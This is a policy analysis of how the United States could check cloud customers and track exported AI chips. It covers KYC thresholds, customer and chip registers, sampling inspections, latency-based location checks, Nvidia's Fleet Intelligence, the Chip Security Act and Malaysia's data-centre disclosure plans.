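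Each provider would have needed a written customer identification programme. According to Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer*, it would have had to make its foreign resellers run one too, and to ask every potential customer enough to establish whether the customer was American or foreign. It would then have had to verify the identity of foreign customers. The National Law Review reports that the checks extended to beneficial owners, with the same 25% and substantial-control tests that Egan and Heim use. *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* (2024) points out that this was more information than many companies collected at the time. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers that trained highly capable AI models.

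The department could have exempted providers from the identity checks if they ran an approved programme to detect and deter abuse of their services. This makes sense for cyberattacks, because a server attacking a hospital behaves differently from one hosting a shop. It would work less well for export controls. A Chinese company training a language model uses its chips in much the same way as a French one, so the provider would have to check their identities to tell them apart.

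Public comments closed on 29 April 2024, and the department does not appear to have adopted the proposal. President Trump revoked the AI order, one of the proposal's two bases, in January 2025. The proposal would have covered data centres in the United States, which the November 2026 rule does not. An operator in Virginia therefore seems to have no comparable duty to trace the owners of a foreign tenant.

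### Remote users of chips in China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) requires narrower customer checks for sending Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China and Macau. The applicant must get a description of the know-your-customer procedures from the company that will receive the chips, and send it to BIS. The applicant must also confirm that military users, weapons programmes and parties on certain restricted lists will not get remote access.

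If the recipient will rent out the chips, the applicant must list all intended remote users that are located in, are headquartered in, or have an ultimate parent in any of eight places: Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. Mondaq (2026) describes the list as including addresses, ownership and intermediaries, though the regulation requires only a list. The November rule uses the longer list of embargoed countries, so a data centre that screened only for those eight places would miss a tenant from Cambodia or Myanmar.

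The list has no exemption for small customers. A Chinese cloud company with 3,000 Chinese tenants for its H200s would apparently have to name all of them, even those renting one chip for a few hours. It would also have to predict who its tenants will be, because it supplies the list before it has the chips. The paragraph on remote users does not include a way to add tenants later.

The applicant must also verify that neither a recipient that rents out the chips nor any tenant will pass on the weights of models that tenants train to "any end user not previously disclosed" in the licence, or pass them on without BIS's authorisation. Read literally, this would stop a tenant from publishing its model for anyone to download, as many Chinese developers do. BIS wrote that it would routinely check that applicants' certifications were accurate, though it would notice a published model much more easily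 than an undisclosed tenant.

### When a data centre won't answer

The November 2026 rule requires the chip supplier to obtain, and be able to produce, information about a foreign data centre's checks on its customers. This includes whether someone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls any customer. BIS had already told the industry in May 2025 to screen customers more strictly, according to Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related To Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

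A data centre should find out more about a tenant than whether it is a restricted-country company. A Dutch company with a 20% shareholder in Beijing still has its headquarters in the Netherlands and may have no parent company. But the shareholder is an owner, so the data centre should know about it and be ready to tell the supplier.

Holland & Knight write that BIS will presume the supplier had "knowledge" of a prohibited use if the data centre cannot or will not give enough information. According to Katten, the supplier can avoid the presumption by resolving the red flag before it ships. That option matters when the data centre withholds information for an innocent reason, such as a confidentiality clause. The data centre might instead let an independent auditor inspect its customer list and certify that companies from restricted countries rent less than the threshold of 12 million aggregate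 TPP. BIS could help by confirming whether it would accept such a certificate.

The presumption does little against a data centre operator that gives prompt but false answers. The supplier has no contract with the operator's tenants, so it can't easily check what the operator tells it.

Katten recommends that operators write the checks into their contracts. The customer would declare what it will use the chips for and promise not to resell access to restricted-country companies, and the operator could audit the customer, suspend it or end the contract. Katten also recommends that lenders ask about a data centre's customers before financing it. A lender can withhold money before construction starts, which may influence an operator more than a BIS audit several years later.

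### Can providers concentrate on a few customers?

Checking every customer this thoroughly would be a lot of work. Egan and Heim would require full checks only when a customer's total computing use reached the amount needed to train a leading model. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they could convert a customer's billed hours into a number of operations without looking at its code or data.

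Egan and Heim suggested starting at about the level of GPT-4, a leading model of 2023. With 10²⁶ operations as an illustrative threshold, and H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, the number of chip-hours is:

10²⁶ ÷ (989.5 trillion × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 70 million

The provider would get warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would cut off a customer that reached it without completing the checks. A customer with 20,000 H100s would pass 80% after 117 days and reach the threshold after 146, which leaves a month to finish the checks. With 100,000 H100s, the provider would have less than six days. But Egan and Heim point out that orders of this size normally involve a sales team and advance requests, so the provider could complete the checks before the contract starts.

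*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues for concentrating on the small number of customers that build the most advanced systems, whose projects cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Its proposal also covers AI companies that run their own data centres, which could otherwise avoid the checks by treating themselves as internal users instead of customers.

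This argument is convincing if the goal is to find out who is training the most powerful models, but much less convincing for the November 2026 rule. A Chinese company that rented 758 H100s for a year would exceed that rule's threshold from the first day. But it would use only about 6.6 million chip-hours, less than a tenth of the illustrative amount, so it would never trigger the first warning.

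The number of customers at the top also depends on how often the government raises the threshold. Egan and Heim expected the computing power used for training to double every six to 12 months. At that rate, leading projects would be eight to 64 times larger after three years, and many ordinary developers could pass a threshold that once applied only to the leaders. Raising the threshold would keep the number small, but by then better algorithms might have made smaller projects dangerous.

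Egan and Heim's suggestion of a tiered system is more useful here. Providers would make light checks on all customers and full checks on the largest. For export controls, the light check would have to establish where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. The full check would begin well below 12 million TPP for any customer with owners from restricted countries.

### Resellers, short rentals, inference and split jobs

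Suppose a reseller rents 6,000 H100s from a cloud operator and divides them among 40 customers. The operator would run a full check on the reseller but could still know nothing about those customers. If ten of them are Chinese and rent 100 chips each, they have 15.8 million TPP between them. The rule may require the operator to count them together, which would put it over the threshold even though each customer was too small for anyone to have examined closely. The reseller would therefore have to identify all its customers and give the operator a running total for those from restricted countries.

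Short rentals leave little time for checks. A customer that rents 2,000 H100s for one day uses 48,000 chip-hours, a tiny fraction of any training threshold, and may finish before the provider has reviewed its paperwork. The provider can solve this by refusing large same-day orders from customers it has not already checked. This would annoy some honest customers, but only the first time they place such an order.

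Egan and Heim left inference, the running of finished models, out of their scheme. They expected most customers to fall far below the threshold or far above it, which is plausible for training but less so for inference. A company that serves a million users may need 300 chips in the morning and 3,000 in the evening, and its use may grow steadily for years. BIS now counts access for inference as well, so the provider has to track the largest number of chips a customer can use at one time as well as the chip-hours it bills.

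A customer could also split its work among providers, as some bank customers split cash deposits to stay below a reporting limit. If it used 30% of the threshold at each of four providers, it would use 120% in total without triggering a 50% warning at any of them. As with unlinked data centres, splitting work this way is awkward for training one large model but easy for inference.

Providers could catch some of this by comparing customer lists. American competition law may restrict such sharing, and Egan and Heim recommend that the government publish guidance on it. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest. This method would find a company that used the same registration number at both providers, but four shell companies with different numbers would not match unless the providers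 had also found their common owner.

### A register entry for a cloud customer

A customer register would save providers from repeating the same inquiries. The customer would apply once, BIS or an approved verifier would check the evidence, and the customer would get a number that any provider could look up. A data centre could then give its chip supplier a list of these numbers as part of the information the November rule requires.

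An entry could contain the following:

| Field | What the customer supplies | How the verifier checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Legal name and form, registration number, registered office | Extract taken directly from the company registry |
| Headquarters | Where senior managers work and make decisions | Leases, staff records and, for large customers, a visit |
| Managers | Directors and senior managers, with identity details | Identity documents and restricted-party lists |
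| Owners | Every company up to the ultimate parent, everyone with 25% or substantial control, and any restricted-country shareholder | Registries, the share register and shareholders' agreements |
| Funding | Who pays for the chips and who finances the customer | Bank records and loan agreements |
| Use | Training or inference, and for whose benefit | Contracts with the main clients, then the pattern of use |
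| Limits | Maximum aggregate TPP at one time and total operations a year | Providers' billing records |
| Supply chain | Data centres, resellers and other cloud providers | Confirmation from each of them |
| Onward access | Whether the customer may rent out the chips, and to whom | Its own customer records |
| Status | Conditions, date of approval and expiry date | Set by BIS |

The owners field goes further than bank checks usually do by recording restricted-country shareholders with stakes below 25%, because they could affect how closely BIS wants to watch the customer. A listed company can't name every shareholder, since they change daily, so it could report only holdings above 1%, much as under the abolished scheme for data centres.

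The use field has to cover clients as well as tasks, because § 744.24 also applies to models trained for somebody else. A customer that writes only "model training" has not said who the model is for.

Approval could last one year. Before renewing it, the verifier would get a new registry extract, repeat the checks against restricted-party lists and compare the customer's use that year with the limits. If the customer did not reply, the approval would lapse. A customer with stable ownership and several clean renewals might get three years, which would give the verifier more time to examine new applicants.

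The customer would have to report some changes before its approval came up for renewal. It could have 30 days to report a new director or office, but it would need BIS's agreement before it moved its headquarters, acquired a new ultimate parent, or gave a restricted-country investor a board seat or a stake of 10% or more. If it went ahead without asking, its approval would end on the day of the change, and the provider would cut the customer's access to below the licensing threshold until BIS had decided. A new owner can start using rented chips within minutes, so this rule is stricter than that of the validated end-user programme, which generally requires only a prompt report.

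### A start-up in Lisbon

Suppose a drug-discovery start-up in Lisbon wants to train a model on 1,000 H100s for six weeks. It rents them from a reseller in Dublin, which has rented them from a data centre in Norway. The start-up's two founders own 23% each, a Portuguese fund owns 30%, and a Singaporean investment company whose parent is in Shanghai owns 24%.

The start-up will have access to 15.8 million TPP. It will perform:

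1,000 × 989.5 trillion × 0.4 × 3,628,800 seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about 1.4% of 10²⁶, so a check based only on training thresholds would not flag the start-up. A check for 25% owners alone would identify the Portuguese fund but not the founders or the Shanghai company. The entry would still list the founders, because they run the business, and the Shanghai company, because the owners field includes smaller shareholders from restricted countries.

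The start-up is not a restricted-country company, since its headquarters are in Lisbon and the Shanghai investor is not its parent. BIS might want to know whether the investor can appoint a director, veto decisions or obtain the finished model. If the model is for a pharmaceutical company in Shanghai, the rental needs a licence even though the start-up is Portuguese. If the answers are satisfactory, BIS approves the start-up for 16 million TPP at one time and 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations in the year.

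The start-up gives its number to the reseller, which passes it to the data centre. The data centre looks up the number and sees that the approval is valid, what its limits are and when it expires, but not the founders' home addresses. The data centre also gives the start-up a separate login, so that the start-up's use is not hidden in the reseller's total.

In the third week, the Singaporean investor offers to buy the Portuguese fund's 30%, which would bring the investor's share to 54%. The Shanghai company would then be the start-up's ultimate parent, and the remaining three weeks of the rental would need a licence. Under the register's rules, the start-up has to ask BIS before the sale goes through. It could also wait three weeks, or drop to 757 chips.

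If the start-up's owners sell it without telling anyone, the data centre may not find out until the share register changes, which could be after training has finished. Monthly registry checks would help only if the Portuguese registry were up to date. The start-up would face penalties and lose its approval, but its new parent company would still have the model.

### Privacy, cost and forged documents

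Cloud companies offer their customers privacy, and some offer "confidential computing", which uses hardware encryption to prevent even the provider from seeing what a customer is doing. Egan and Heim say their scheme needs only billing data and basic facts about the cluster, such as how its chips are connected. According to Heim and colleagues, providers can probably use such data to tell whether a job is training or inference, but not what data a model is learning from. More research is also needed to make these methods hard to fool. A provider can therefore measure how much compute a customer uses while protecting its secrets, but has to trust much of what the customer says about its purpose.

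The identity details raise a different privacy problem, because a database with the home addresses and passport numbers of AI executives would attract hackers and foreign intelligence services. The verifier could keep the documents apart from the part of the register that providers consult, and delete them after a fixed period. Nationality needs particular care. Recording it may help to match a name against a sanctions list, but a nervous provider could use it to turn away immigrants. The November rule concerns where owners are located and where companies have their headquarters, so if a Chinese citizen founds a company in Lisbon, the founder's citizenship should not count against the company.

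Egan and Heim cite estimates that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. Those totals are discouraging, but banks have vastly more customers than cloud providers do, and most of those customers have little money. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the Lisbon start-up's rental costs about $2 million, so a $10,000 check would add 0.5%. For a student who rents eight chips for a weekend, the same check would cost far more than the rental, which is another reason to have tiers.

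Official estimates may understate the work. BIS expected its January rule to bring 100 more licence applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application. That might be enough to fill in the form, but hardly enough to find out who a cloud company's tenants are. The government also needs staff. The 2024 federal budget gave the Treasury's financial crime unit $229 million, including funding for 350 staff. By comparison, Mondaq reported in January 2026 that Congress had passed a budget giving BIS at least $10 million to enforce its end-use and end-user restrictions on advanced chips.

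Forged documents are the easiest type of fraud to deal with, because a verifier can check the registry directly instead of relying on the customer's copy. Shell companies are harder to detect because their documents can be genuine. Egan and Heim hoped that a US requirement for companies to report their beneficial owners, which began in January 2024, would help. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so a verifier may now find it harder to establish who owns an American shell company than a British one.

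The provider can still look for inconsistencies. A company with two employees and a $20 million rental should be able to explain who is paying. Logins and data transfers may point to a country other than the one where the customer is registered, though a careful user can disguise them. Because few companies rent thousands of chips, Egan and Heim think government investigators could also make their own spot checks, though they couldn't do this for every bank account.

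### What banks' checks have caught

American banks have had to report certain transactions since the early 1970s. According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the requirement for more than a decade, and few banks complied. In 1985 the authorities fined the Bank of Boston $500,000, and reports from banks rose sharply. Customers also became more evasive, with some splitting their money between days or accounts because banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day. Congress eventually made this a crime.

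This is good evidence that companies take checks more seriously after a large fine, but poor evidence that the checks find criminals. A bank that fears a fine has a reason to report every doubtful customer, and the extra reports may include no more real launderers. Egan and Heim don't estimate what share of money laundering banks detect, but they report that shell companies were still making enforcement difficult half a century after the requirements began, despite international standards and 166 national intelligence units that share information about suspicious money.

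Cloud providers have fewer large customers to examine than banks do, and can follow them for months. But a bank can miss many small criminals without disaster, whereas one missed customer with 20,000 chips could train a powerful model. BIS could measure how well the checks work by setting up test companies with false owners and having them try to rent chips. If 30 out of 100 succeeded, BIS would have a better measure of the checks than the number of reports, and could see which providers had let the test companies in.

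## What can be registered and checked after the chips arrive?

A customer that passes every check before a sale can still send its chips abroad a month later. To notice this, officials need a record of where each chip should be and a way to check whether it is there. In September 2026 Avellar and Grunewald reviewed methods that the United States could put into practice within about a year. These are their ratings of the methods that apply after delivery:

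| Method | How established | Effectiveness | Access to the data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | Established | High | Invasive |
| Fixed cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
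| Recalling random chips | New | High | Relatively invasive |
| Timing signals to the chip | New | High | Not invasive |
| Auditing each cloud customer's use | New | Medium | Relatively invasive |

The ratings are the authors' own judgement, as they acknowledge, and do not come from tests. "High" means even a well-resourced buyer with links to a state would struggle to evade the method.

Most of these methods work much better with a chip register. An inspector who counts 640 chips learns little without knowing that there should be 800, although a building obviously too small to hold the chips its owner bought would be suspicious even without a register.

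### Six events in a chip's life

A chip register has an entry for each chip or server, with its serial number, owner and location. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS keep one, but do not set out who would report each change. The duties could be divided like this:

| Event | Who reports it | What changes in the entry | What officials can compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale | The seller, then the buyer | Owner | Invoice and customs entry |
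| Installation | The data centre operator | Site and rack | Delivery record |
| Move | The owner, then the receiving site | Site | The carrier's tracking data |
| Resale | The old owner, then the new one | Owner and perhaps site | Licence, if the sale needs one |
| Failure | The operator, then the repairer | Status, and the replacement's serial number | The manufacturer's warranty records |
| Scrapping | The owner, then the recycler | Entry closed | The recycler's records |

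Most events are reported by two companies, so neither can change the register alone. If a Malaysian data centre with 100 eight-chip servers secretly sold 20 of them, the register would still list the serial numbers of all 800 chips there, but the owner could not show the next inspector 160 of those chips.

The owner could claim that the 160 chips had broken. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia processors at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a site with 800 chips would replace about four a year, so 160 failures would be hard to explain. Someone could still steal one or two chips a year and report them as broken, unless broken chips had to go back to the manufacturer.

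The register would miss chips that nobody entered, including those sold before it began. Avellar and Grunewald would like it to cover reexports but doubt that every country's government and resellers would cooperate. BIS could add some older chips by requiring owners to register them before receiving their next delivery. For new chips, it could start with the monthly reports that suppliers already file for some American buyers, if it added serial numbers to them.

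The database itself would probably be inexpensive. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that a bill allowing the Commerce Department to keep such a record would require ten more staff and cost $12 million from 2026 to 2031. The estimate covers writing the rules, processing licences, identifying unlicensed exporters and reporting to Congress, but does not seem to include sending inspectors to data centres around the world.

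### Periodic declarations

BIS could also ask each owner to confirm its stock of chips every six months, as its rules for pre-approved data centres required until November 2026. This would cost little and could begin quickly. An honest owner would find some of its own mistakes while preparing the list, but a dishonest owner could resubmit the previous one.

An auditor could test the declarations by picking some chips at random and tracing them through contracts, shipping documents, carrier tracking and warehouse records. A forged invoice would then have to match records held by other companies. Avellar and Grunewald think language models could do much of the reading. They still rate the effectiveness of document checks as low, because a moderately well-funded smuggler can forge papers or hide behind a complicated company structure.

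### How many chips does an inspector have to see?

Before an on-site inspection, the company would send its inventory, a map of the racks and the names of the staff who will guide the visit. The inspector would then choose serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. If a share p of the registered chips is missing, the chance that a random sample of n chips includes at least one missing chip is about:

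1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chips in the sample | Chance if 1% are missing | Chance if 5% are missing |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 64% |
| 59 | 45% | 95% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 300 | 95% | Almost 100% |

The size of the site makes little difference to these figures. A sample of 300 gives about the same chance of noticing that 1% of the chips are missing at a site with 50,000 chips as at one with 10,000. But 1% of 50,000 is 500 chips, which would be a serious loss. The inspector would need to check about 1,500 chips at the larger site to have a 95% chance of noticing that 100 were missing.

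Inspectors also have to spread the sample across servers. A smuggler is likely to take whole servers, so checking all eight chips in a server reveals little more than checking one. If 1% of servers are missing, checking all 104 chips in 13 servers has a 12% chance of finding one missing, while checking one chip in each of 100 servers has a 63% chance.

The formula holds only if the inspector notices every missing chip in the sample. The replica servers in the Super Micro case allegedly carried serial-number stickers, and prosecutors accuse one defendant of impersonating an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. If an inspector recognises only half of the replicas, the chance that a sample of 300 exposes a 1% loss falls from 95% to 78%. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the people showing them around are those named in advance, look for tampered labels and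 test whether the equipment runs. For stronger proof, the inspector could verify a sampled chip's identity using its built-in cryptographic key.

Poor record-keeping can also make an honest operator look guilty. Suppose a site replaces 0.45% of its chips in a year and reports none of the failures. An inspector who checks a sample of 300 would have about a 74% chance of finding at least one discrepancy, even though no chips were stolen. The inspector should therefore ask for an explanation before accusing anyone.

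Inspectors who visit only known sites will not find hidden ones. Avellar and Grunewald point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which relied heavily on visits to individual facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began combining inspections with wider information about each country's nuclear capabilities. An export agency could similarly compare its register with data on purchases, construction and electricity use.

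Inspections are also the most labour-intensive method, so Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for high-risk exports and suspicious cases. The Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that this would fully close the gap in the agency's resources. They propose that BIS accredit private auditors to do some of the work. No such system exists yet, and BIS would have to check the auditors too, especially if the data centres choose and pay them.

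### Cameras and couriers

Inspectors can avoid some travel by watching a data centre through fixed cameras. United Nations inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands, and the International Atomic Energy Agency uses cameras in tamper-indicating containers. For data centres, Avellar and Grunewald suggest cameras that prove their identity cryptographically, each in view of at least one other camera. They favour one commercial model but could not confirm that it records its location and the time in the video, so the system may need further development.

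On a video tour, a staff member carries the camera and the auditor decides where it goes. The auditor might ask to see rack 14 and have somebody hold up a code chosen a moment earlier. Such requests make a recorded video useless and a live fake harder to produce. But the auditor sees only what the camera shows, and a replica that would fail a hands-on test could look convincing on screen.

Avellar and Grunewald's more unusual proposal is to choose serial numbers at random and require the owners to send in those chips within 24 to 48 hours. Staff at a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office would check the chips and return them. A sample of 300 would have the same 95% chance of finding a 1% loss, without anyone visiting 300 servers.

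They think this would be a small burden because data centres already swap out failed chips, and they suggest that BIS lend replacements in the meantime. This seems reasonable for H100s, but in newer systems several processors can share a board, so an operator might have to send all of them. The embassies would also need secure storage and staff who can recognise a fake.

The deadline may be too long for the method to deserve its high rating. A smuggler could fly a chip from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur in an afternoon and hand it to a courier the next morning. Using an established courier, as the paper suggests, would show where the parcel was sent from but not where the chip was the day before. Recalling chips would be most useful against smugglers who no longer control the chips they sold, since a broker would struggle to get its Chinese customer to return one chip from a running server.

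### Power and network records

A large difference between a site's electricity use and its declared chips can be a reason to inspect it. Nvidia gives a maximum power of about 10.2 kilowatts for its own eight-chip H100 server, so 10,000 chips in 1,250 servers could draw:

1,250 × 10.2 kilowatts ≈ 12.8 megawatts

If the servers never draw more than 4 megawatts during a year, most of them are either lightly used or missing. The low draw could have an innocent explanation, such as a lack of customers.

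Power records can't replace a count of the chips. Tom's Hardware argued that it is "virtually impossible" to work out how many AI processors a site has from its power consumption alone, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). A 4-megawatt supply could run about 390 fully loaded servers or many more lightly loaded ones, and other equipment uses electricity too. A site could lose 1% of its chips without a noticeable change in its electricity bill.

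Records of traffic between servers can show roughly how many chips are training a model together. Operators already collect such data to keep their systems running, so storing it for an auditor would be fairly cheap. But the operator controls the records, and there is no agreed way to turn them into a count of chips.

### Timing a signal

Location verification can use the time a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random challenge. The chip signs it with its own secret key and sends it back. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so if the round trip takes one millisecond, the chip is at most this far away:

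(200,000 km/s × 0.001 s) ÷ 2 = 100 km

The response time only shows that the chip is within a certain distance of the landmark server. If a server in Singapore gets an answer in one millisecond, the chip could be in Singapore or across the strait in Malaysia.

The estimate becomes looser when the chip takes time to sign the answer, when network equipment is busy or when the cable takes a detour. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the maximum distance. The limit is also larger if a signal can travel faster than it does in ordinary fibre, for example by radio. At the speed of light in a vacuum, each millisecond allows about 150 km.

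In some places, even a loose estimate of a chip's location can be enough to rule out China. Kuala Lumpur is about 2,500 km from Shenzhen, and a signal would need at least 17 milliseconds to make the round trip at the speed of light in a vacuum. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets a valid answer from the chip within ten milliseconds, the chip is not in Shenzhen. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so a few milliseconds of delay there could make it unclear which country the chip is in.

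Avellar and Grunewald describe several ways to interfere with the check. An owner can slow the chip's answers by sending traffic on a detour. This can only make the chip look farther away, but an inspector may not be able to tell it from an ordinary network problem. An owner can also use private high-speed cables to make a chip look nearer than it is, which works against a system that estimates distance from typical internet delays. A system that relies only on the physical limit avoids this problem, but it will leave the location of more honest owners' chips uncertain.

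An attacker could also take over a landmark, or steal a chip's key and use another device to respond in its place. To reduce these risks, Avellar and Grunewald recommend many landmarks near high-risk countries and a register that ties each chip to a site. The register would also give officials a reason to call a chip's owner if, for example, a chip that should be in Malaysia had not responded for two weeks.

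The check works only when chips are powered on and connected, so it doesn't cover chips in transit or in a warehouse. This is a serious gap, since smugglers can divert chips before anyone installs them. BIS could set a deadline, counted from the date of sale, for each chip's first response.

The costs are low compared with chipmakers' profits. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware (the basic software built into the chip) and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. They report that a rudimentary version has worked on H100s, but give no error rates and no results against someone trying to cheat. The method's high rating is therefore based more on sound physics and a prototype than on field evidence.

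### Nvidia's own tracking

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already reports where a data centre's processors are. The customer installs a program that sends information about the chips to an Nvidia cloud service. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Nvidia had developed software that estimates location from the chips' data and network delays. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported in May that the service was available for free.

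In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs explains that Nvidia's software cannot switch chips off. Jacobs doubted that it would do much against smuggling because operators could decline to use it. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that the software would become compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 processors and that Nvidia will also inspect sites after delivery.

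How well this will work is unclear. Nvidia has not disclosed penalties for refusing, and TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that the company has not given a timetable or the exact method for verifying locations in audits. The number of chips covered also doesn't show how many diversions the software would catch. Nvidia lists the H100's generation among the chips it supports, but offers cryptographic proof of identity only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. For an H100, officials would have to rely more on software that the operator controls.

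Nvidia's record with Megaspeed is a reason for someone other than Nvidia to check too. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late October or early November 2026 that the company had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the chips. Bloomberg had reported that Megaspeed imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw. Counting installed chips reveals a diversion only if someone compares the count with the number delivered.

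### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to make exporters use methods like these. In early December 2026, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had agreed to include the Act in the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act has a good chance of becoming law. The Senate's version of the bill contained the Act in November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

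In June, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed text for the House's version in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Eastland's sources said the measures had changed very little in the final negotiations, but the details could still differ.

Under the June text, the Commerce Department would have 210 days to recommend methods to Congress, 270 days to propose regulations and one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips sent to or moved between foreign countries. The department could accept:

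- regular on-site audits or inventories
- regular statements from an American company, its subsidiary or another reliable company that all the chips are accounted for
- signals timed from a landmark server
- other methods that give significant confidence that nobody has illegally diverted the chips to a country of concern

A company could therefore comply without any electronic tracking. An American cloud company could rely on a statement only after showing that it keeps continuous, secure control of its chips. The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies, and make companies report when a check fails or somebody tampers with it.

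The text would also let the department keep a record of each chip's location and current end user, and demand the information it needs from companies that design, make, sell, guard or distribute the chips. These powers would provide a clear legal basis for a chip register but would not require the department to set one up. The department could also recommend letting chips with approved mechanisms go to more countries. Exporters might welcome that as something in return for the extra checks.

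Huizenga included several limits in the Act. It would not direct the department to require a device that stops chips working outside a set area, a kill switch, or any physical change to the hardware for location checks. It would not cover chips in the United States. The department could waive the requirements if they unduly harmed American companies' competitiveness, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed analysis.

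The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, later said that Nvidia's staff had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", though not in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's announcement in November makes it hard to argue that tracking is impossible. The association still has a point about testing, because a tool that works for a cooperative customer may fail against a smuggler.

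### What Malaysia can do that Washington can't

The United States can stop supplying a Malaysian company, but it needs Malaysia's agreement to search the company's building. Malaysia can require a permit before chips leave the country, demand customs documents from the shipper and make disclosure a condition of running a data centre. Its customs officers can also stop a shipment at the port.

Malaysia already uses some of these powers. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports that since July 2025 the country has required permits for American AI chips to leave. But it requires no import licence and did not require data centres to identify their end users. Officials could therefore have a record of a lawful export without knowing how many chips had arrived.

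On 12 November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the country would legally require data centres to report their electricity use and the number of AI processors they import. The government also wants to know who operates each site and where it is, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The law does not exist yet, and the Digital Ministry expected to present a data centre bill to parliament in 2027. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) adds that the disclosure duty will apply only to processors under US export controls.

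A chip count helps, but the minister did not say whether operators would also have to report models and serial numbers, or whether officials would inspect the sites. Suppose a site reports importing 10,000 chips, and Malaysia has approved the export of 1,200 of them. About 8,800 should remain, minus any that have failed. Without serial numbers, the owner could hide missing chips from an inspector by borrowing replacements from another site.

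Malaysia's early response to Megaspeed shows that a host government also needs suitable laws and evidence. Johari said at first that he could not see which law would justify an investigation if the company's Malaysian subsidiary had bought the chips for its own use in data centres. He also said that some tenants had imported chips and later re-exported them, but then told journalists he had not seen documents proving it. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* describes a plan to check customs declarations and shipping manifests for proof.

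A host government may be reluctant to check data centres closely if they bring in a lot of investment. Malaysia approved data centre and cloud projects worth 123.5 billion ringgit in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of all the investment it approved, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. But those data centres need American chips, which gives Malaysia a strong reason to cooperate with the US. It has promised to tell operators not to host or serve companies the US has blacklisted.

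### An international register

Malaysia and the United States each have information the other lacks. If the United States recorded 12,000 chips leaving for Malaysia and Malaysian customs recorded only 10,000 arriving, both governments would know to look for the missing 2,000. They could compare serial numbers without creating a new international organisation.

Even friendly governments do not always share such information. In November 2026, Singaporean authorities said they had received limited information or assistance from their American counterparts during a 2025 investigation into several companies, including Megaspeed. A shared register would make routine comparisons easier, but it would not make a government hand over intelligence it wanted to protect.

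*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much more ambitious register that would follow chips through the global supply chain and work alongside customer checks and location verification after sale. The register is meant to support a "pause button" that could stop anyone from training AI models with more than an agreed amount of computing power. The proposal borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, under which international inspectors check what countries declare.

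A register for export controls would help the United States find out whether its chips have reached China, while a register for a pause would also need to cover chips in American data centres. China has little reason to help enforce controls aimed at it, but it might accept inspections if the United States accepted the same ones. Al Ramiah and colleagues do not assume that governments are willing to do this now. A register shared by the United States, Taiwan and the main Southeast Asian importers would be much easier to start, although chips could still disappear into countries outside it.

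### Who is using the chip?

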